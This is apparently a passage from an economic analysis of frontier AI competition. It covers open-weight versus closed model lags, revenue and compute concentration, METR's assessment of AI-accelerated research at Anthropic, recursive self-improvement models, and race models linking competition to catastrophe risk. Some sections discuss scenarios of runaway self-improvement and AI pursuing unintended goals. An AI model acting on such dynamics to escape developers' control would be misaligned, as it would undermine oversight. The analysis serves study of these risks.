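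Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, is six to seven months behind the leading closed models. Researchers at Anthropic found a slightly shorter lag for one particular ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber exploits by itself about five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so, Claude Mythos Preview, though the two models may not be equally good at it. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the gap has "broadly held" since July. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matched a closed model from June.

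| Estimate | Skills tested | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, with held-out tests | 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General, with held-out tests | 6 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
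| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

All these estimates compare models that evaluators could test, but developers don't always release their best ones. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In CAISI's tests it scored 57% at developing exploits, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, so a ranking of public models at that time left out the strongest one. Ordinary releases also come after a delay, as OpenAI's o1 probably did. If the leader holds each model back for three months and the follower for one, a four-month lag between releases means a six-month lag between finished models. So six months seems a better guess than three for the lag in general ability.

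### The same lag can mean a bigger gap

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes it possible to convert a lag in months into a gap in ability. It uses data from the evaluator METR on task length, meaning how long a task would take a skilled person if the model completes such tasks half the time. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind on this measure, and that closed models double their task length every 5.5 months. The ratio between them is therefore

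2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 1.74

When the leader can do 12-hour tasks, the follower can do tasks of about seven hours. The ratio changes a lot with the pace of progress, even if the lag stays at 4.4 months:

| Time for task length to double | Leader's task length, relative to follower's | Follower's task length when the leader's is 12 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 months | 1.3 times | 9.1 hours |
| 5.5 months | 1.7 times | 6.9 hours |
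| 2.75 months | 3.0 times | 4.0 hours |

Epoch AI's index suggests that progress has sped up in this way. The highest score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 159.4 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. By November 11, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), a rise of about 2.2 points a month since April. A follower four months behind would trail by about 4.5 points at the slower pace and 9 at the faster one. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds new results. OpenAI's o3, for example, had 144 points in the October 2025 list and 147 in the May 2026 list.

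The conversion also casts doubt on the four-month estimate. In the first five months of 2026, the average gap between the best closed and open-weight models was eight points, or about seven months of progress at 1.1 points a month. Epoch AI resolves uncertainty in favor of the trailing models when it measures the gap in months, but not when it measures it in points.

Some evidence suggests that followers are catching up faster. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, finds that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. If open-weight and leading models both kept improving at their current rates, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But copying a method that works is easier than finding the next one, so a follower's pace while it is behind is a poor guide to how fast it could improve at the frontier.

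*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis (2026), divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each, a leading developer jumps ahead with a new approach and followers then work out how it did so. The analysts find that open-weight models have matched the first closed model of each new era in half the time it took in the era before. This finding rests on only three eras, and the analysts chose the models and tests for each. It also measures catch-up only with the first model of an era, which the leader has usually replaced by the time anyone matches it. If catch-up time halves while progress doubles in speed, the follower is just as far behind in ability as before.

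### First place among the closed developers

The leading closed developers are much closer to each other. The list of scores behind Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate shows which company had the top released model:

| First place from | Developer and model | Score | Days before another developer took over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | 150.0 | 103 |
| November 18, 2025 | Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 23 |
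| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | 70 |
| February 19, 2026 | Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 14 |
| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 | 49 or more |

Some of these changes are effectively ties, such as GPT-5.2's 0.3-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, because the margin of error on each score is several points. Release dates also affect who leads, because a company can choose to release a finished model just after a rival's. The list still shows that the top developers were close. In late February 2026, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were within 1.4 points of each other, while the best open-weight model was more than eight points behind Google's. Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed two months earlier.

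A company can fall behind the leaders for a while and then recover. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026, the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. It tied with Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 was then eight points above Gemini 4 Argon's. That gap is as large as the average gap between closed and open-weight models earlier in the year, so the leading group isn't always as close together as it was in February.

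The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* defines an "AI Economic Frontier" as the models that offer the highest quality available at their price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier rose from two to eight, and models typically stayed on it for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models for cognitive tasks grew from nine in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the price of a given level of quality fell by nearly 80%. The OECD also cites *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer et al., 2025) as evidence that the frequent turnover affects both big technology companies and specialized AI developers.

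These figures are good evidence of competition on price but weaker evidence that capability has spread. A developer can reach the OECD's frontier with a modest but very cheap model, so the eight developers on it may not all be able to build the best model in the world. The count of 47 gives a tiny company the same weight as OpenAI. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic, meaning a few large firms dominate it, and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

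### Revenue, usage and chips

Revenue is far less evenly spread than capability. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and describe the market as having been an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly". Zhipu, which had the best open-weight model that June, had $105 million in revenue in 2025, according to CAISI. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If it doubles again in 2026, Anthropic's revenue will be about 300 times as large, although Zhipu's model was only about six months behind.

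Usage looks quite different. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many developers' models. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the developer with the most requests on OpenRouter. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter's customers are likely to be unusually willing to switch models, and its figures leave out ChatGPT, the Gemini app and everything companies buy directly from a developer.

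Nobody can reliably count all open-weight use, because businesses can run the models on their own computers. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use them widely, but much of this use is hard to track. Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues note that this is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March, though the two figures are several months apart.

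Prices explain much of the contrast between usage and revenue. When AISI ran its simulated network attacks, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the AI companies' list prices. At those prices, DeepSeek would have to process 71 times as many tokens as Anthropic to earn the same amount. A company could therefore lead in usage and still have little money for its next model. Customers also mix suppliers. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, half of developers used both open-weight and closed models.

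Computing power is also concentrated, at least by country. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A few suppliers of chips and cloud computing also dominate their markets. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. The five largest American technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected them to spend $660 billion in 2026.

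None of this gives each developer's share of computing power, because chip owners rent out many of their chips, sometimes to competitors. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) traced such relationships among about 9,700 organizations using more than 13,000 public documents, but they warn that these documents leave out private deals.

### Does the leader have more experience or just more money?

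The lead in AI has passed repeatedly among a small group of companies that stayed several months ahead of most other developers. If experience had strongly reinforced leads, the company in first place should have pulled away from the others. This pattern is compatible with rapid spillovers, where followers soon learn much of what leaders know, but also with experience playing no part.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) give the best-known version of that explanation in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They describe fierce competition among the leading developers, but they think economies of scale and economies of scope (savings from making several products together) could lead to more concentration. They particularly worry that the market could tip toward one developer, and that companies that own several stages of the supply chain could use one stage to gain an advantage in another.

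Economies of scale arise because training a model costs the same however many people use it:

cost per unit = development cost / units sold + cost of serving one unit

Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and $2 per million tokens to serve. A leader that sells 400 trillion tokens has an average cost of $4.50 per million, and a follower that sells 100 trillion has an average cost of $12. The leader's average cost is 63% lower without any learning by doing. If the follower sold as many tokens as the leader, its disadvantage would disappear immediately.

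Spillovers weaken economies of scale too. If the follower can learn from the leader's work and develop an equally good model for $200 million, its average cost falls to $4, below the leader's. That helps explain how developers with little revenue can charge so much less than the leaders. A leader can respond by spending more to keep its model better, since customers who need the best model will pay for it.

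The OECD's list of risks to competition in AI models includes scale economies in training and serving models and, separately, "durable leadership through cumulative learning". It does not estimate how much each contributes.

Nobody could reliably separate the effects of current spending and accumulated experience using only a few years of steep growth. Suppose every developer triples its spending each year. Its total spending to date is then always 1.5 times its spending in the latest year (1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5). A leader that spends four times as much as its rival this year has therefore also spent four times as much in total. If the leader has the better model, current spending and accumulated experience explain its advantage equally well. Wartime production data helped with a similar problem because output rose and then fell, but AI spending has not yet fallen.

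Newcomers with large budgets and little experience provide a partial test. Elon Musk's company xAI started in 2023, and by July 2025 its Grok 4 was level with the best released models on Epoch AI's index. Two years and a great deal of money were enough to reach the frontier, but xAI apparently used far more computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks later, with a score 2.6 points higher and an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a seventh as many. OpenAI's longer experience could explain the difference, but so could better data, different staff or a different split between experiments and final training. Epoch AI also labels both compute estimates speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

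Moonshot is close to the opposite case. Its Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, less than two points below GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Training it took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about a tenth of what OpenAI had used. A theory based only on the size of a developer's training budget would not predict this. Moonshot could have gained from spillovers, including distillation, or from general progress that was reducing the computation every developer needed for training. It could also have gained from what it learned by building its own earlier models.

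A sudden cut in one developer's computing power would separate the two explanations better. The developer would keep its accumulated experience, so if its models immediately fell further behind, current scale would be the more likely cause. If they fell behind only gradually, experience was probably sustaining them. American limits on chip exports to China are the closest thing to such a test, but they have changed several times, and companies may have found ways around them. Economists would also need each developer's yearly spending on experiments, training and serving, which most companies keep secret.

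## Could AI that does AI research make a small lead permanent?

When a developer's AI speeds up its own research, each advance can help produce the next, so a small lead could grow. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. Whether such a speedup makes a lead permanent depends mainly on how soon rivals speed up too, how much they can copy, whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, and who has the chips.

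### A model that works before anyone can buy it

Unlike a memory chip, an AI model can help design its successor. Developers need only staff and chips to gain this kind of experience, whereas they need customers to get user data. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its core business plan is to use each model to build the next, and that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

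The developer can start using a model in its research well before releasing it. Until then, rivals can't distill the model and may not even notice that the leader has sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could reflect a single jump in ability rather than a lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

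Rivals also have their own models, so the leader's research advantage comes from how much better its best internal model is than theirs, and a small difference gives only a small advantage.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

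Their main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index. They compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
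| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The alternative analyses make different assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, and most fit the data about equally well. Across these analyses, a year of research now produces between 13 months and almost three years of progress at the old pace. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

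The figure of 1.4 does not measure how much other developers have sped up. METR suggests it is lower than 1.9 either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, close to 2^0.8 = 1.74.

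In the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Outsiders therefore have to trust the evaluators' judgment that the full evidence supports a doubling. They can check only benchmark scores on well-specified tasks, and many of those benchmarks are close to saturated.

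Anthropic said it wanted the redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". It evidently believes that rivals could use what it has learned about speeding up research, and that it can keep at least some of this from them.

### A threshold met by expectation

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy. A developer can meet this threshold by making two years of normal progress in one year, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even more acceleration (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026).

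Under the policy, Anthropic can count either a doubling it has observed or one it expects. Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The statements can both be true because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

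The statement is therefore a forecast by the company with the most information, not a second measurement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

The observed pace was already close to the threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models as of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

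No other developer seems to have let outsiders make a comparable assessment, so nobody can tell from public evidence whether Anthropic has sped up more than OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress in general had accelerated on three of four measures, but reasoning models seem to have caused this. The method behind them reached DeepSeek 130 days after OpenAI announced it. A burst of faster progress can therefore come from a new method rather than from AI doing research, and the developer that introduces the method may not keep it to itself for long.

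### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower and doubles its pace. One unit of progress is what either developer used to achieve in a month. The gap then depends on whether the follower also speeds up:

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap if the follower never speeds up | Gap if the follower doubles its pace after four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
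| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 8 |

If the follower never speeds up, after a year it is behind by 16 months of progress at the old pace, and the gap keeps growing. Comparing the two developers' current models would understate the problem. The leader was at the follower's present level only eight months ago, but the follower will need 16 months to reach the leader's.

If the follower doubles its pace four months after the leader does, the gap settles at eight months of progress at the old pace. Both developers now cover that distance in four months, so the follower is still four months behind.

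The same is true of any speed-up that the follower repeats four months later. If two developers have the same resources, feedback from AI to AI research does not by itself lengthen the time lag between them, but it widens the gap in ability, as any faster progress does. A rule that slowed the use of AI to build AI would narrow that gap if everyone followed it.

Nobody has measured how long a follower takes to get the same speed-up. The best guess is probably the current capability lag, a few months, because a follower's model should become useful for research at about the same capability level as the leader's did. The delay could be longer if the speed-up also depends on software and working habits that the leader developed around its model, or shorter if the leader sells access to a model almost as good as the one it uses.

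### How much has to leak

The table above also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Suppose instead that its own research produces half a month of old-pace progress each month, and that it also closes an eighth of the gap by hiring, reading and distilling. Before the speed-up, this keeps it exactly four months behind, since 0.5 + 4/8 = 1. In general, the gap settles where

gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / share of the gap closed each month

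| | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | Lag, in calendar months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the speed-up | 4 | 4 |
| Leader doubles its pace | 12 | 6 |
| Leader doubles its pace and follower doubles its own research | 8 | 4 |
| Leader doubles its pace and half as much leaks | 24 | 12 |

A follower that copies part of the leader's work stops falling further behind even if its own research never speeds up. In the second row, the gap reaches about 10 months after a year and never exceeds 12. But secrecy could be valuable to a leader that has sped up, since halving the leak doubles the final gap (last row).

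These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has estimated what share of the leader's extra knowledge spreads to its rivals each month. The leader probably reduces that share when it uses models internally before releasing them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could improve its own design to become far more capable than anything else within weeks or hours, rather than years. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes, on average, slightly less than one more, and grows rapidly if the average is slightly above one. If he was right, a small difference in how well an AI improves itself could matter more than a large difference in budget.

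Hanson thought that progress comes mostly from many small innovations made by different teams. Firms buy, copy and adapt each other's work, so a single project would struggle to improve itself faster than the rest of the world improves. He accepted that AI could make the economy grow much faster, but expected many firms to share in the growth.

In terms of the learning models, Hanson expected a high spillover coefficient and Yudkowsky a low one. They also disagreed about where the important discoveries would come from. One project might make them all if a few deep insights about the design of minds are enough. But if an AI needs a vast stock of knowledge and many separate improvements, a project that relies only on its own work gives up most of what is available.

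The history of language models looks more like what Hanson described. Developers have needed enormous budgets, improvements have come from many companies, and the lead has changed hands repeatedly. But almost all of that history comes from a time when people did most of the research, so it can't refute a prediction about what happens once AI does most of it. Developers are also moving away from the open exchange that Hanson's argument relies on. And a company with tens of billions of dollars could pull far ahead of its rivals just as well as the small project Yudkowsky had in mind.

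### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

Forethought, a research organization, has tried to work out when the chain reaction would sustain itself. Its models concern the software side of AI, meaning better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. They rely on a quantity called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

software efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r

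This is the learning curve again, with efficiency in place of cost and r in place of b. But lower costs in a factory don't automatically produce more experience, whereas if AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient provides twice as much research effort on the same chips. Progress accelerates when r is above 1, because the extra effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and slows down when r is below 1.

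The table shows how long five doublings of efficiency would take if the first took six months and the number of chips stayed fixed:

| r | Equivalent learning rate | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for five doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 29% | Twice as long | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 50% | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 56% | 11% shorter | 2 years |
| 2 | 75% | 29% shorter | 1.4 years |

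A self-sustaining loop therefore needs a learning rate above 50%, much higher than the roughly 20% that economists found for chips. But the two rates measure different things, and AI software has improved far faster than chip factories did.

Forethought's Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated in 2025 that r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both a loop that fades quickly and one that accelerates sharply. They guessed that fully automating AI research would have about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten, after allowing for this uncertainty and an eventual limit on software efficiency.

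If r is below 1, the leader's acceleration fades and the follower has time to catch up. If r is above 1, the gap in ability grows until the leader approaches the limit, which a follower that keeps going reaches later. The lead would last beyond that point only if the leader used its temporary advantage to gain something else, such as most of the world's chips, or to stop the follower from continuing.

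Recent data have not settled the value of r. Lifland and colleagues had a more detailed model of the loop. Less than three months before November 2026, even its most aggressive version gave a chance of under 4% that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times that month. After METR's report, they kept only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate, and the median date at which AI could replace all of a company's human researchers became February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 times in May 2026, the model's forecast moved later. Two or three uncertain data points can evidently move these forecasts a lot, so the forecasts are weak evidence about how long a lead would grow.

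### Experiments and harder ideas

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains in three steps why doubling progress requires much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

AI improves because software gets better and because developers use more computing power for training each year. If software normally provides 60% of progress and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve (2 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast for AI progress to double in speed. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

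Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that labor and experiments matter equally, so that

pace of software progress = constant × √(research labor × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, research labor then has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, or four to nine times.

The last step is that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner, so the speed-up from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Cotra concludes that AI may now have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, though a much higher or lower figure is plausible.

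Anthropic's staff estimated in informal Slack polls in October that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little information about risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

Other figures are hard to convert into research speed. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports one of the measures Anthropic published in September. If the work Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, and nothing else changed, research would be only 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up is possible only if AI also makes people much faster at the work they still lead.

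Anthropic has also reported an eightfold rise in its output of code. METR's Kwa uses this figure to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers achieve, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree with the analysis. If the researchers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and each line of code still required as much time on that work, their output of code could at most have doubled. So either AI sped up the other work too, or researchers now write much more code for each idea. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. The extra experiments were presumably less promising on average than the ones people already ran.

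Experiment time is the limit most likely to slow the loop, because a faster researcher still has to wait for a training run to finish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic's redactions include the analysis behind this finding.

### When chips become researchers

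A shortage of chips slows a follower more when AI does the research. Under the formula above, a follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of its computing power improves its software at √(1 × 0.1) = 0.32 times the leader's pace. If AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on chips too. Good human researchers can then no longer make up for part of the shortage, and the follower's pace falls to √(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.1 times the leader's.

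This may be the most likely way for a small lead to last, and it doesn't require the leader to know anything the follower doesn't. It applies mostly to Chinese developers and small companies. The leading American developers are probably much closer to each other in computing power, although none of them publishes enough to confirm this. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project before METR reached a conclusion.

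Theft could erase a lead in know-how at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. But a thief with a tenth of the chips could run only about a tenth as many copies. It would match the leader's know-how at first, then begin to fall behind again unless it found more chips.

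## Is competition in AI safer when capability is concentrated or when it spreads?

Economists' models of an AI race suggest that the most dangerous case lies between concentrated and widely spread capability, when several developers are close together and each believes that a small lead will win a large prize. A developer that is far ahead can take the time to be careful, and developers that can't get ahead of each other have nothing to gain by hurrying. But these models mostly leave out what one powerful developer might do with its position, and what criminals might do with a model that anyone can download. The most specific current proposal for slowing the race would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model in their research, which is longer than some of the leads that top closed developers have held over each other.

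### Why learning makes developers hurry

A developer that learns from its users has reason to release a model early and sell it cheaply, because the value of what it will learn lowers its dynamic marginal cost. Testing the model for longer delays that learning. How much the delay matters to the developer depends on how long it expects the lead it gains from learning to last.

Suppose that releasing a month early earns a developer an extra $100 million for every month its lead lasts. A month of testing would instead cut the chance of an accident costing the company $20 billion by five percentage points, which is worth $1 billion to it. If the lead lasts four months, early release is worth only $400 million, so the company should test. If the lead lasts five years, early release is worth $6 billion and the testing no longer pays, although the accident is just as likely and just as bad. (An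 accident would also harm people outside the company, and the company has less reason to count that.)

Spillovers weaken the incentive to release early. If s is 0.3, a unit of experience adds 1 to the developer's own total and 0.3 to each rival's, so it widens the gap by only 0.7. Fear that AI-assisted research will make a lead permanent strengthens the incentive to hurry. Companies can learn from this research without releasing a model, so they are tempted to skip the tests they should run before using a model internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom".

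### How much caution a lead buys

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled this trade-off as a single race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

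If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one always wins, and its safety level is

leader's safety = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and e is 0.5, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.4, for a payoff of just under 0.4. Letting the leader win gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so it has no reason to try. If the lead were only 0.2, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would rise from 20% to 60%.

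The table applies the model's formulas to a case where capabilities range from 0 to 4. Here, a team that abandons all precautions gains as much as a quarter of that range.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
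| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Going from two teams to five usually raises the chance of disaster. The exception is in the bottom row, where it falls from 5% to 4% when teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

The model supports concentration most strongly if the first developer to build powerful AI wins for good. So far, though, the lead has changed hands every few months, and companies that fell behind have kept competing. A company that expects another chance next quarter has less reason to take risks to get ahead now. The model will fit AI development better if AI-assisted research makes a small lead permanent, or if developers come to believe that it will.

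### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own. But in the model in *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), public information is on balance less risky than private information, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically.

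The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which makes the race as decisive as possible. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that a state which overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability and too little in safety. A developer that keeps its best model secret could lead competitors to make the same mistake, since they have to guess how far ahead it is.

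Secrecy also makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting how fast they develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low and restrain themselves without government intervention if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other, much as in the models of price wars.

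In a simple version with a constant risk, both firms do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing if

annual risk of disaster > (1 − speed of safety research) × annual profit growth from racing

where the speed of safety research is a fraction of the fastest possible development speed. If racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves half as fast as racing, the threshold is a 5% risk each year. But that is only what the firms would prefer jointly. Each also gains at the other's expense by getting ahead, and if a firm can hide its progress until it deploys, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

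### One lab, three labs or no secrets

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the number of developers might matter. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for capability research, knowing that moving faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but adds to a risk of catastrophe that all the labs share.

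A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

number of labs × discount rate + (number of labs − 1) × value of a month's head start × prize's share of industry value

For three labs, that is 3 × 0.25% + 2 × 7.5% × 0.5 = 8.25%. Under a rule that binds every lab, the prize no longer rewards speed, and the threshold is just the discount rate of 0.25%. The results are very different:

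| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

With only one lab, the formula gives 0.25%, the same threshold as the common rule. Gan finds that complete and immediate sharing of capability research has the same effect, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research raises the risk at the one frontier they all share. In this model, total concentration and total diffusion are equally safe.

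Real spillovers are slower and only partial. They shrink the leader's lead without removing the reward for being ahead, so they could produce the close race that Armstrong and colleagues found dangerous. A follower that gets a third of what the leader learns is close enough to threaten the leader and still gains by overtaking it. Whether a higher s makes AI safer may therefore depend on its starting value, but neither model includes intermediate values.

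Gan's percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed. If researchers learned nothing about safety during a delay, slowing down would only lengthen people's exposure to risky systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs. Gan also interprets catastrophe as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and the model leaves out misuse, the main objection to publishing everything.

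### People in a laboratory race

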